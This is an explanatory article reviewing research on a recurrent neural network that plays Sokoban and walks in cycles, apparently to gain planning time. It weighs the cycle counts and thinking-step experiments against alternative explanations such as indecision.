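# Pacing in Sokoban agents: moving in circles to gain computation time

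## The puzzle, the network and why a wasted move can buy computation

A small neural network trained to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call this pacing, and argue in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that it gives the network more time to plan before the first push. The network does a fixed amount of processing per move and carries its memory from one move to the next, so it can keep developing its plan during a wasted move.

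Most of the team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization in Berkeley, California. Nearly all the direct evidence about pacing comes from this group's work on a few related networks that it trained. If the explanation is right, a system trained only on reward has learned to give up some of that reward for more computing time, without being told to.

### Sokoban and its dead ends

Hiroyuki Imabayashi created Sokoban in 1981; the name means "warehouse keeper". The player moves around a grid of floor squares and walls, one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is directly behind it. The player solves the level by pushing every box onto a target square.

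Sokoban is hard because the player can push boxes but never pull them. In the level below, `#` is a wall, `@` the player, `$` a box and `.` its target.

```
######
# .  #
# $@ #
#    #
######
```

The player can solve the level by moving down, left and up, which takes them around beneath the box and pushes it onto the target. Stepping left first pushes the box against the left-hand wall, and that one step makes the level unsolvable. The player would have to stand inside the wall to push the box away from it, so the box can only move up and down that column and can never reach the target. A box in a corner cannot move at all. With four boxes on the board there are subtler traps, such as a box that sits on its own target but blocks another box's only path.

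Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete (cited in Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). Roughly, this means that on boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method is fast on every level.

A player can always undo a walk by walking back, but can't always undo a push. So the safest time to work out a solution is before the first push, when nothing has gone wrong yet and waiting does no harm.

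### The levels and the reward

FAR.AI used puzzles from *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018), a collection of computer-generated boards of 10 by 10 squares, each with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always walls, so the playable area is 8 by 8. The collection has three sets. The unfiltered set has 900,000 training levels, plus separate levels for validation and testing. The medium set (450,000 training levels and 50,000 validation levels) and the hard set (3,332 levels) contain puzzles that earlier trained networks failed to solve.

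In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) describe how they chose those puzzles. For the medium set, they took a small trained network that solved about 95% of the easy levels, wiped its memory after every move, and kept the new levels that it failed ten times. For the hard set, they used a larger network with its memory intact, trained until it solved about 85% of a mixture of easy and medium levels, and again kept the levels it failed ten times. The medium set therefore contains many levels that a network fails when it has to start afresh at each move. Taufeeque and colleagues counted cycles on this set, where extra computation probably helps more than on an ordinary level.

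FAR.AI's agent loses 0.1 points for every step. It gains 1 for placing a box on a target, loses 1 for taking one off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. If it solves a level in thirty steps, the median solution length in the unfiltered training levels, it earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points before any discount for delay. An evaluation game stops after 120 steps even if the level is unsolved. Guez and colleagues list a penalty of 0.01 per step for their networks, a tenth as much, so conclusions about how much waiting hurts the score in one setup may not apply to the other.

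### Learning from reward alone

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A "model-free" program has no model of the game to consult. This network has no rulebook, no simulator for trying out moves before making them, and no built-in search procedure like a chess engine's. It takes in the board as a small colored image and produces two outputs: a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of the reward still to come. When a game goes better than the estimate, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the moves in that game more probable, and when it goes worse, less probable. The algorithm has no explicit instruction to plan or wait. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step.

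Taufeeque and colleagues ran this process for about two billion steps of play on unfiltered levels, using IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience from many games in parallel. Each of about 391,000 rounds collected 20 steps from each of 256 games. The finished network solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium validation levels. For comparison, they trained a ResNet, a common type of image-processing network, which has no memory from move to move. It had more than twice as many parameters and solved 97.9% of the unfiltered levels and 59.4% of the medium ones.

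### DRC(3,3)

The main network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), an architecture that Guez and colleagues designed in 2019. An LSTM is a standard kind of recurrent network, which has a memory that it updates at each step. Learned "gates" control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. The convolutional version, or ConvLSTM, stores this memory as a map of the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update to a square depends on that square and its immediate neighbors.

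DRC(D,N) stacks D such layers and runs the stack N times per move. DRC(3,3) therefore runs three layers three times per move. Each run through all three layers is called a tick.

At each move, an encoder turns the image into a map of features, which goes to all three layers. The first layer updates its memory, the second builds on the first's output, and the third builds on the second's. The third layer's output then feeds back into the first, and the next tick begins. After the third tick, a small final network converts the last layer's map into the move probabilities and the reward estimate. Three layers times three ticks gives nine layers of sequential computation.

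The network has 1,285,125 parameters, usually rounded to 1.29 million. Guez and colleagues reported about two million for theirs, but later confirmed to the FAR.AI team that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the published counts were typos.

The network carries its hidden state from one move to the next. This state holds 64 numbers for each square in each layer, 19,200 in all. Many game-playing systems need a memory to keep track of what is out of sight, but here the whole board is visible at every move. The network can instead use its hidden state to continue unfinished computation from earlier moves.

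Nine layers might also be too few because each layer's filters cover only 3 by 3 squares, so detailed information travels just one square per pass, although a separate channel spreads a coarse summary of the whole board at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found in a 2025 study of the network's internals that it builds plans by extending stretches of path square by square from the boxes and the targets. A long route with several turns would then need more passes than a short one.

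### What a circle does for the network

If the player in the small level above walks up, right, down and left, it returns to its first square with the box untouched. The game is in the same state as four moves earlier, but the network's hidden state has changed. On each move, the network ran its nine layers, starting from the hidden state left by the previous move. Its first choice of move therefore had nine layers of computation behind it, and its next choice from the same square has forty-five. The four extra moves lower the score by 0.4 points.

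A network without memory doesn't benefit from moving in circles. The ResNet computes its output from the current image alone, so it would produce the same probabilities each time it returned to the first square. If it always took the most likely move, it would repeat the circle until the game timed out.

The problem stays almost unchanged while the player walks in circles. The walls, boxes and targets, which make the puzzle hard, stay where they were. But each step changes the player's square, which slightly changes the image and the route to the first push. Part of the added computation presumably goes into keeping track of these changes.

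An agent that could stand still would not need to circle. Some games offer a NOOP ("no operation"), an action that changes nothing. FAR.AI's agent could only move in four directions, and in the May 2025 version of their paper, Taufeeque and colleagues give this as the reason it had to pace. An agent beside a wall can walk into it and stay in place, but this is only a rough substitute for a NOOP because it still uses up a move.

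Research from outside FAR.AI supports the idea that computation accumulates from one move to the next. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained Sokoban agents with and without a memory carried between moves, keeping computation per move about equal. At the smallest amount of computation they tried, the best agent with memory needed four layers, while the best one without needed eight and still earned less reward. They also compared a two-layer and a four-layer agent, both with memory, by training simple readouts to predict each agent's future movements from its internal state. The four-layer agent started a level with a more complete plan, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost identically overall.

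Anokhin and colleagues give the example of an agent that refines its plan while walking down a corridor, where the next move is easy and the hard decision comes later. Pacing would work the same way, except that the agent creates the easy moves itself. They ran experiments on how best to use a fixed amount of computation, but did not study cycles separately.

The architecture guarantees that a circling agent gets extra computation, but this doesn't establish that the agent circles for that reason. A poorly trained agent that moved aimlessly would get the same nine layers per step, and any improvement in its plan would be a side effect. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires experiments on the behavior.

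### The discovery that waiting helps

By 2019, researchers already knew that extra computation improves these networks' play. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know whether a network with no built-in planning machinery could learn to plan. They took what they called a behaviourist approach, asking whether the network coped with unfamiliar levels, learned from relatively little data, and improved when it had more time to compute, as one would expect of a planner. They set aside the many definitions of planning that require an explicit model of the world and deliberate look-ahead within it.

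To test the last of these, they took trained networks and overrode their moves at the start of each level with an action that did nothing, up to ten times in a row. At each of these steps, the network received the same first observation and updated its hidden state before play began. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the success rate of the DRC networks rose by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory is a flat list of numbers with no map of the board, showed no such gain.

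The researchers added the waiting only after training, so the DRC networks had never trained with it. Their hidden states still kept changing in useful ways while the board stood still, which suggests that the learned computation can simply run for longer. Guez and colleagues described it as a strategy that the network refines through a series of identical steps. FAR.AI found a gain of nearly the same size in its replication.

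In that experiment, people decided when the network should wait. FAR.AI then found that the network sometimes waits without any intervention, using up its own moves.

### Cycles, plans and search

A cycle is a sequence of moves that starts and ends in the same game state. Anyone can count cycles in a recording without knowing what happens inside the network. Pacing means going through cycles in order to gain computation time. This may explain some cycles but not others. For instance, after a bad push makes a level unsolvable, the agent may wander until time runs out, making accidental cycles that serve no computational purpose.

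A thinking step is a pause that the experimenters force, as in the 2019 test. They give the network the same observation again and let it update its memory, but do not carry out the move it chose. Unlike a step in a cycle, a thinking step does not even move the player.

A plan is a sequence of future actions that researchers can read from the network's hidden state and that affects what the agent does. Search means that the network generates several possible plans, evaluates them by their likely results, and chooses the best. A few extra thinking steps would help a network that searches, but they would also help one that keeps extending and repairing a single plan. A benefit from waiting is therefore decent evidence that something plan-like is improving, but much weaker evidence of search.

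FAR.AI's position on search has changed across the paper's three main versions, which also differ in what they measured. The first, a workshop paper from July 2024, relied on behavior: success rates with and without thinking steps, counts of cycles, and the course of training. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary for general readers from the same month, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) conceded that "the exact details of the internal planning process remain mysterious".

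In the October 2024 version, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes, simple linear models that read the agent's intended moves from its hidden state. Editing the state along the directions the probes had found could change what the agent did. They also altered the network so that it could play on boards larger than 10 by 10. They wrote that the evidence "highly suggests" an online search algorithm, but acknowledged that they could not rule out rules of thumb that take several steps to compute. They based this conclusion mostly on the agent's behavior. In the hidden state, they had found a plan that influenced the agent's moves, but no sign of several plans held at once or of anything that would choose between them.

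In May 2025 they extended the analysis to the ResNet and to DRC(1,1), a smaller network with one layer and one tick per move. They also weakened their claims about search, reporting with low confidence that they had found no explicit search in the network. The paper had included the basic measurements of cycles since July 2024.

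## What the agent does when left alone

### One level in detail

The FAR.AI team first illustrated the behavior with a single level from the medium validation set. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the workshop version of the study, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) label the boxes A to D, their targets a to d, and squares of plain floor x, y and z.

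The agent walks down to y, up to c, down to z, back up to y and then to z again, all without touching a box. It then solves the level by pushing A onto its target, moving B to x and C to the square where B started, and finally pushing B, C and D onto their targets. When the researchers gave it six thinking steps first, it went straight to A and played the same solution.

The researchers sorted levels by how six thinking steps changed the result, looked at the first ten in each of three groups, and chose one illustrative example from each. This level comes from the group that the agent solved faster after thinking, which makes up about 19% of medium levels. In the other two levels they describe, the agent starts by pushing box C instead of wandering. The example shows that the behavior exists and what it looks like, but it is weak evidence of how common the behavior is.

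The route is a little odd for an agent that is only gaining time. It visits three separate places, as if its destination kept changing, when it could get the same computation by stepping back and forth between two neighboring squares. This is weak evidence, because every step carries the same 0.1-point penalty, so stepping back and forth would not earn a higher reward.

### How the researchers count cycles

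To study pacing beyond single cases, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a definition that a program could apply. In their LessWrong post, they count as pacing "whatever creates a cycle in the sequence of environment states". A program can find these cycles by checking whether the player and the boxes are all in the same positions as at an earlier step. This test doesn't depend on why the agent came back, so it picks up accidental cycles along with any real pacing.

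Nearly every cycle is a walk that moves no boxes, since pushes are hard to undo. Each step moves the player one square on the grid, so a walk that ends where it began takes an even number of steps. The shortest is one step out and one step back, which gives DRC(3,3) eighteen extra layers of computation at a penalty of 0.2 points. Walking into a wall changes nothing on the board, so it is a cycle of one move under a literal reading of the definition.

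A wandering agent produces many overlapping cycles. In the level above, one cycle runs between the first and second visits to y, and another between the first and second visits to z. The z cycle begins before the y cycle ends, so the researchers merge them into one. Without merging, a single bout of wandering could add dozens of cycles to the total. The drawback is that a two-step hesitation and eighty steps of aimless walking each count as one cycle.

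On the medium validation levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 cycles after merging. They do not state how many levels this count covers, but they used all 50,000 levels in the set to measure the effect of thinking steps. If they did the same here, the agent made about 0.27 cycles per level. Some levels may contain several cycles, so at most about 27% of levels would contain any.

The forum post says the network paces "often", and Taufeeque and colleagues write in their 2025 study of its internals that it "often pauses for a few steps before acting". The October 2024 version of the main paper says "on occasion", which fits the count better. On a set of levels chosen because earlier networks failed them, the agent apparently gets through roughly three quarters without a single counted cycle.

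The team shows cycle lengths only in a histogram and gives no average or median. The closest they come to stating a typical length is "a few steps."

### Most cycles start early

More than half of the cycles start within the first five steps of a level. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, gives a median start of step 4 and a mean of 8.3. The mean is about twice the median because a minority of cycles start much later, some after step 40.

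For comparison, if cycles started at an even rate through a thirty-step game, only one in six would start in the first five steps. We would expect this surplus of early cycles if the agent circles to gain time for planning, since planning is most useful before the first push. But some of the surplus may arise because cycles mostly fit into stretches without pushes, and nearly every game opens with such a stretch, as the player walks to its first box. An agent that sometimes turned around for no reason while walking would also make some early cycles.

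The smaller network, DRC(1,1), also circles at the start of levels. This makes it less likely that the behavior is a quirk of one trained network, though both networks share the same basic design and were trained by the same team on the same levels.

The agent's behavior after a cycle also seems to fit pacing. If the agent circles until it has a usable plan, it should then get on with the level. Taufeeque and colleagues checked a stretch of play after each cycle, equal in length to the cycle, and found no new cycle in 98.8% of cases. Merging probably accounts for part of this. If the agent returns to a square it visited during the cycle, with the boxes unmoved, the return counts as part of the same merged cycle. A new cycle can begin only after the agent stops retracing its steps, and after a two-step cycle only the next two moves are checked. The 98.8% figure would be more informative alongside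 the same measurement for stretches of play that did not follow a cycle.

The conference slides describe the agent as "waiting for the eureka moment when it thinks it can solve the level". This implies that something in the network registers that the plan is ready and ends the circling. The counts don't support a claim that strong, since the start times only show when cycles begin.

### Does the agent pace more on harder levels?

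The best-known description of the finding, from FAR.AI's summary for general readers, is that "on harder levels the agent paces around to get enough computation". The May 2025 version of the paper describes the agent pacing "in complex situations", and the 2025 study of the network's internals describes it seeking computation "when needed". All three imply that the agent circles more on harder levels.

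The team has not published a test of whether cycling varies with level difficulty. They counted cycles only on medium levels, not on the unfiltered or hard sets, and did not compare easier and harder levels within the medium set.

The claim rests on a related result about thinking steps. For each medium validation level, Taufeeque and colleagues counted the thinking steps the agent needed before it first solved the level, and computed the shortest possible solution with A*, a standard search algorithm. They report in the summary that levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer shortest solutions, so extra time helps on levels that are harder in this sense. A well-trained agent left to itself would plausibly take more time on those levels, but it could also circle at the same rate everywhere and benefit only on those with long solutions.

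Even the result about thinking steps depends on how one measures difficulty. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also measured it by the number of positions A* examined before finding a solution. In the workshop version, they found only a weak positive correlation between this number and the thinking steps the agent needed. By October 2024, they reported no correlation. They suspect that A* and the network use different heuristics, so a level that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

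Garriga-Alonso and colleagues first suggested that the agent chooses when to pace. They speculated that, as training goes on, the agent needs to think on fewer levels and gets better at recognizing them. They have published the trained network and the A* solutions, so others could check this.

Counting all cycles in each level would overstate how much more the agent paces on harder levels. It solves 99.3% of unfiltered test levels but only 42.8% of hard ones, and after a mistake that makes a level unsolvable, it can only wander. Cycles would therefore be more common on harder levels even if the agent never paced to gain computation time. A fair comparison would count only the cycles before the first push.

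### Cycles with other causes

The most obvious accidental cycles come after a push that makes the level unsolvable, when the agent can only circle until time runs out. In another case study in the workshop paper, the agent pushes box C too early, which makes it impossible to get box B onto its target. It puts the boxes it can still move onto their targets and then "remains mostly still". Since it has no NOOP action, it presumably walks into walls or moves back and forth between a few squares.

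Taufeeque and colleagues count 13,702 cycles, which is hard to reconcile with how often the agent fails. It fails on 23.4% of medium validation levels, which would be about 11,700 levels out of 50,000. A failed game lasts 120 steps, and the board has at most 64 squares to walk on, so an agent that has stopped pushing boxes must soon return to a square it has already visited. If each failed game added one late cycle, late cycles would make up most of the total, but the researchers report that most cycles start in the first five steps.

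A few explanations are possible. The team may have run fewer levels than the full set, which would mean the agent makes more than 0.27 cycles per level. They may have left out most of the circling in games that were already lost, so that the start times describe only part of what the agent does. Or the agent may keep pushing boxes into new positions until time runs out, though it seems unlikely to do so in thousands of games. Under either of the first two explanations, many early cycles would still need explaining, but 0.27 would look like a minimum.

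The researchers also built a nearly trivial level that produces a cycle at the start. It has one box next to its target, and the player can reach the box by equally good routes on the left and right. The agent takes three steps along the right-hand route, walks back to where it started and then goes left. The detour adds six moves and lowers the score by 0.6 points. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as very different from the best behavior, which is to pick either route and stick to it.

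On this level, the agent circles near the start, touches no box and then solves the puzzle. The extra steps look more like a false start than a way to gain computation time, though in a recording they would look just like pacing. The level has almost nothing to work out, and readings of the hidden state suggest that the agent set off before it had a complete route. The path that the researchers could read from the network was still growing toward the box during the first three moves, and the agent turned around once the path had reached it. The extra steps did give the network time to finish its plan.

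In a third kind of case, the agent moves boxes. On one level from the medium training set, which this network was not trained on, it tries to put two boxes on the same target. It pushes the first one on, pushes it off to make room for the second, then pushes the second off to put the first one back, and repeats this indefinitely. The reward for placing a box and the penalty for removing it cancel out before discounting, so each round leaves the agent with only the penalty for the steps it takes.

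Taufeeque and colleagues compare this with Sussman's anomaly, a problem that Gerald Sussman described in 1973. Some planning programs finish one goal before they start on the next. They fail when reaching the second goal requires undoing the first, because the steps toward the two goals have to be interleaved. On this level, each box taken alone has a sensible plan that ends on the right-hand target, and the agent never settles which box should go elsewhere. The team rarely saw such cases, and in most levels the network handles boxes that depend on one another.

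### Pacing or indecision

The toy level suggests another explanation for early cycles in general. When a level begins, the hidden state contains no information about it. The network chooses its first move after only nine layers of computation, and its plan is still changing quickly over the next few moves. One half-formed plan may send the player toward one box, and the next may send it toward another. If the player steps left and then right as a result, it has completed a cycle that served no purpose.

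The team's own methods give this some support. When Taufeeque and colleagues collected data to train their probes, they left out the first five steps of each game because the plan is still forming then. Most cycles start in those same steps. A commenter on the team's LessWrong post similarly suggested that the behavior might come from "confusion".

The agent gets the extra computation under either explanation, but the two differ on what training did. If the agent is pacing, training made circling more likely because games with circling turned out better. If the agent is merely undecided, training never favored circling, and the cycles come from poor first moves that training hasn't corrected.

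The median cycle starts at step 4, which doesn't fit the simplest form of either explanation. By then the network has already processed the board several times and its memory is no longer empty, but an agent that needed time could have started circling on its first move. Perhaps the opening moves are often ones that any plan would need, such as the way out of a corridor, and the agent doesn't need extra time until its first real choice.

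Taufeeque and colleagues address a related worry, that the agent circles only because it needs more training. They point to the ResNet, which had the same amount of training and is much worse at Sokoban, but almost never makes a cycle. That much training is therefore enough to remove cycles that do serious harm, and they believe it would probably also remove cycles that do moderate harm.

However, circling can lower a ResNet's score much more than DRC(3,3)'s. A ResNet that starts to circle is likely to get stuck, and if it circles for a whole game it scores −12, whereas a typical solution earns about 11. DRC(3,3) loses 0.2 points on a two-step cycle. Training could easily eliminate the ResNet's mistake while leaving much of DRC(3,3)'s in place.

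## Forcing the agent to think first

If the agent circles to gain computation time, it should circle less when experimenters give it extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the start test, they gave the agent thinking steps before its first move on a level, whether or not it was about to circle. In the replacement test, they went back to the moment before each recorded cycle and gave the agent thinking steps there.

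Most cycles disappear in both tests, which makes the two easy to confuse. In FAR.AI's summary for general readers, Taufeeque and colleagues report the result of the replacement test but illustrate it with a plot from the start test. The start test covers only the start of a level, when the network's memory is still nearly empty. The replacement test covers cycles at any point in a level and matches the amount of thinking to the length of the cycle.

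### Thinking before the first move

With six thinking steps, the network runs its nine layers six extra times on the opening position, so the first move comes after 63 layers of computation instead of nine. The agent then makes about 75% fewer cycles in its first five moves.

Extra thinking steps have a similar but weaker effect on the smaller network, DRC(1,1), removing a little over 60% of its cycles. Each thinking step gives this network only one more layer of computation, compared with nine for DRC(3,3), so it may need a longer pause to get the same benefit. It also plays worse, solving fewer medium levels than the ResNet, so more of its cycles may be plain mistakes.

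When only the first five moves are counted, a cycle that starts slightly later looks the same as one that has vanished. Without a pause, the median cycle starts at step 4, so a delay of two moves would remove many cycles from the count. The replacement test handles this better because the researchers followed the game for longer.

### Replacing a cycle with thinking steps

The researchers replace a cycle of length N with N thinking steps. For example, if the agent makes a cycle of four moves starting from its sixth move, they replay the level up to that point, give the agent four thinking steps, and then let it continue playing.

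The comparison is closely matched because the network runs the same number of times in both games, and the player and boxes end up in the same places. Only the hidden state can differ, since in one game the network has processed pictures of the player walking around, and in the other the same picture N times.

Taufeeque and colleagues did this for all 13,702 cycles. In 86.74% of cases, the agent did not start a cycle on its next move, and in 82.39% it did not start one in the next N moves.

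They also checked whether the agent then played the same way as before. In at least 60% of levels, it followed the same path for 30 moves or more. This is often a large part of the game, since the median solution length in the unfiltered training levels is 30 moves. In these levels, the thinking steps must have done more than delay the cycle by a few moves, and walking the cycle seems to have contributed little beyond the time it took.

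The matching paths are weaker evidence that the agent needed that time. If an agent wandered off by mistake, came back, and then did what it would have done anyway, its later path would also match. Testing this requires removing the extra time, for example by forcing the agent to skip the cycle and immediately make the move that originally followed it. If the agent then played the rest of the level worse, the computation during the cycle must have been useful.

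### Why some cycles survive

In the October 2024 version of the paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compare this result with real cycles, 98.8% of which are not followed by a new cycle within N moves. New cycles are therefore about fifteen times as common after the equivalent thinking steps (17.6%) as after real cycles (1.2%).

Thinking steps did not prevent the remaining 2,400 or so cycles. In three quarters of these cases, the agent started to circle on its first move after the thinking steps. It started a cycle on 13.26% of all such first moves, which is far above its normal rate. If the agent makes about 0.27 cycles per level and a level takes around thirty moves, fewer than 1% of its moves normally start a cycle.

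Part of the gap may arise because merging overlapping cycles inflates the 98.8% figure. After thinking steps, a return to the same squares has no earlier cycle to merge with, so the same walk counts as a new cycle.

Accidental cycles could also widen the gap. After merging, the agent's wandering in a lost level might count as one long cycle that lasts until the game ends, leaving no time for another. If the researchers replace that cycle with thinking steps, the agent still has nothing useful to do, so it starts wandering again. Such a game would count as a success in the 98.8% comparison but as a failure in the replacement test. Even with failures like this, the remaining cycles could still be pacing.

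Another possibility is that thinking steps help the network less than real moves do. In training, the picture nearly always changed after the network chose a move. During thinking steps, the network chooses several moves in a row while the picture stays the same, which may push its hidden state into patterns it never learned to handle.

Or the agent may have planned its route before the pause. Taufeeque and colleagues found that parts of the hidden state represent where the player will go, separately from where the boxes will go. If the network has planned a route toward the wrong box, a short pause may not erase it. The agent would then set off as before and turn back once the rest of its plan had changed.

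It would help to know where the surviving cycles occur. If they are mostly in levels that the agent has already lost, 82.39% understates how well the substitution works. If most come before the first push, many early cycles probably do something other than gain time, or the agent needs more time than the cycle would have given it.

### What thinking steps do for play

Six thinking steps also improve the agent's results. On the medium validation levels, its success rate rises from 76.6% to 81.3%, so it fails about a fifth less often. The success rate is highest at six steps, levels off with more, and drops slightly beyond 16.

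The overall gain hides changes in both directions:

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
| Newly failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a higher reward | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with a lower reward | 5.26% |
| Solved both times, with the same reward | about 50% |
| Failed both times | about 17% |

For every three levels that the agent solves only because of the pause, it fails about one that it would have solved without it. This is some evidence against the network searching in the usual sense. A program that stored the best plan found so far, and replaced it only with a better one, would rarely lose a working solution by thinking longer. The losses fit better with a network that keeps revising a single plan, usually for the better. They don't rule out search, since the network could be comparing several plans and judging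 them badly.

The 18.98% of levels with a higher reward include the back-and-forth example, in which the agent wandered between three places before its first push. Thinking steps carry no penalty, so on such a level the agent gains reward just by no longer walking in circles. The gain would be smaller if it lost 0.1 points for each of the six thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested thinking steps on collections of human-made puzzles from Borgar Þorsteinsson's website. Many of these levels are larger than the 10 by 10 boards the agent trained on. The researchers tried 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps. On most collections, two to four steps helped a little and more did not help further. For example, on a set of 61 small levels made for children, two steps raised the success rate from 86.9% to 93.4%, a gain of four levels. For each collection, the researchers report the best result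 across all step counts, so some of these small gains may be luck.

The right number of thinking steps can vary widely between levels. The agent solves one level only with 32 or more, while another, from the XSokoban collection, needs 128 steps. On a third, it succeeds with up to 16 steps and fails with 32 or more. The agent could not get 128 steps by pacing in an ordinary evaluation game, because the game stops after 120 moves.

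### Slower starts on rescued levels

The levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps give some idea of what the extra time is for. Without a pause, the agent places its first box on a target about four moves too early on these levels, and much earlier than it does on average. With six thinking steps, it takes longer to place each of the first three boxes on these levels, but across all levels the pause barely changes how long it takes to place them.

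Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this as the agent giving up quick rewards for a complete solution. Each box placed on a target earns a point immediately, so an agent that looks only a few pushes ahead tends to take the nearest reward. This does no harm on most levels, but on the rescued levels the early push blocks something the agent needs later.

They also report that the agent places the fourth box sooner after thinking, but this is harder to interpret. Without thinking steps, the agent never gets all four boxes in place on these levels, so the time recorded for the last box is presumably the time limit or close to it. The improvement may only reflect that the agent now solves the level.

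Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe such a mistake in a case study in the workshop version of the paper. The agent begins by pushing box C one square to the right. It then goes back to push box A onto its target, but by then it can no longer get box B onto its own. After six thinking steps, the agent makes most of the same pushes but deals with box A first, which lets it solve the level.

In another case study, thinking makes the agent slower. Without forced thinking steps, it moves box C partway, puts boxes A and B onto their targets, and finishes C and then D on its way back. After six thinking steps, it starts with box B instead and has to walk all the way back to reach A. It still solves the level, but the extra walk wastes moves.

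The agent doesn't circle before its first push in either of these levels when left alone. The pause still changes its play, so thinking steps must do more than replace cycles. The rescued level is also a problem for the claim that the agent paces when it needs more time, because here it needed more time and went straight to box C. The same presumably happens on many of the 6.87% of levels that the pause rescues. If the agent always took enough time on its own, giving it more would help little.

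This doesn't mean that the agent never paces. It may pace in some situations and fail to recognize others in which it should.

### Which levels need more thinking

Levels that need more thinking steps tend to have longer optimal solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this trend in the text of FAR.AI's summary, but the caption under their plot states that solution length does not change with more thinking steps. The caption is probably a mistake, since they repeat the trend for DRC(3,3) in the May 2025 version of the paper. They also report there that the smaller network, DRC(1,1), does not show the trend. More thinking lets it solve additional levels, but the solutions to these levels are no longer than those it finds with less thinking. They take this as a sign that its capacity for planning is limited.

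The way A* works may explain why the number of positions it examines is a poor guide to how much thinking the agent needs. The team's version estimates the remaining work by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls. A* examines many positions when this estimate is misleading, for example when the player must first push a box away from its target. The network extends its paths one square at a time, so it could be slow to find a long but straightforward solution that would be easy for A*.

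The lack of a relationship is still some evidence that the network doesn't explore possible positions roughly as A* does. If it did, levels that take A* more work should also need more thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt that the network performs explicit search, though they note that it could be searching with a different rule for judging positions.

### Levels where haste always fails

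Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, more directly tested the value of waiting. They trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, about an eighth as long as FAR.AI's. Most of the team worked at the University of Cambridge, but one author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, was at FAR.AI, so the work is only partly independent.

They designed 25 levels that penalize acting too quickly, and made eight copies of each by rotating and reflecting the board. In every level, the agent starts close to a box that sits next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Another box and its target are at the far end. The obvious way to start is to push the near box onto the near target, which earns a point but permanently blocks the corridor. To solve the level, the agent must instead push the near box out of the way, go down the corridor to push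 the far box onto its target, and then come back to finish with the near box.

Without thinking steps, the agent solved none of the 200 levels. With enough of them, it solved the vast majority.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether they could get the same effect without the extra time. They edited the hidden state to insert the part of the plan the agent seemed to be missing. In one version, they marked the corridor entrance as a square the player would later step onto, and in another, they marked the near box as one to push aside. They repeated the edit at every tick until the agent moved the near box. With the right edit in the right layer, the agent solved levels it otherwise always failed.

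For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions. In the second of the network's three layers, marking the player's step into the corridor worked very well, while marking the new direction for the box worked no better than a random edit. In the third layer, marking the box's direction worked better than marking the player's step. So an edit's success depends on what it adds to the plan and in which layer, not just on disturbing the hidden state.

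This is better evidence of how the network uses the extra time than a higher success rate alone, which could also come from a clearer reading of the board with no plan involved. Here, a specific piece of plan can replace the thinking steps. A natural explanation is that the network works backward from the far end of the corridor, and its plan has not yet reached the entrance when it makes the first move.

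These levels are also evidence against a simple version of the pacing explanation. The agent could have gained time by stepping away from the box and back. Bush and colleagues did not count cycles, but the agent could solve most of these levels after a forced pause and none without one, so it was clearly not pausing enough by itself. FAR.AI's agent trained for much longer and might do better. The levels are also unusual, and training on ordinary puzzles may not have prepared the agent for the trap.

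### Does the agent circle because it needs time?

In FAR.AI's summary, Taufeeque and colleagues write of the 82.39% figure: "This confirms that the network uses these cycles to formulate a plan." In the July 2024 version of the paper, they write more cautiously that the results suggest the network is "deliberately using more computation by pacing". Both statements go beyond what the substitution shows.

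The replacement test gives good evidence that time without movement can provide most of the benefit of a cycle. This rules out some other explanations. If the agent had a fixed habit of stepping back and forth in certain positions, it should still do so after a pause, since the position has not changed. If it circled to see the board with the player in a different place, seeing the same image again should not help.

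But the agent might also circle because it is undecided. If so, a pause would let the network finish revising its plan before the player moves, and the cycle would disappear, just as it would if the agent were pacing to gain computation time.

A settled plan can be enough to remove a cycle, as Taufeeque and colleagues showed with their toy level that has two equally good routes. When they edited the agent's hidden state on the first step to favor one route, the agent followed it without its usual detour, even though they gave it no extra time. This is only one level, and a very artificial one.

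The 2025 study of the network's internals suggests what this settling might involve. Taufeeque and colleagues found that paths in conflicting directions suppress one another in the hidden state until the strongest remains. Negative signals from obstacles also spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can emerge. This process produces the plan, and while it runs, the network's top-ranked move could easily change from one step to the next. A pause therefore both improves the plan and reduces wavering, so adding time can't show whether the agent cycles to improve its plan or because it wavers.

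The ordinary LSTM in the 2019 test did not play better after a pause, even though its memory could also settle during one. So repeated input does not improve play in every recurrent network. This is limited evidence, though, because the LSTM was a much weaker player and may have had no plan worth improving. The result also covers only success rates and does not include a count of cycles.

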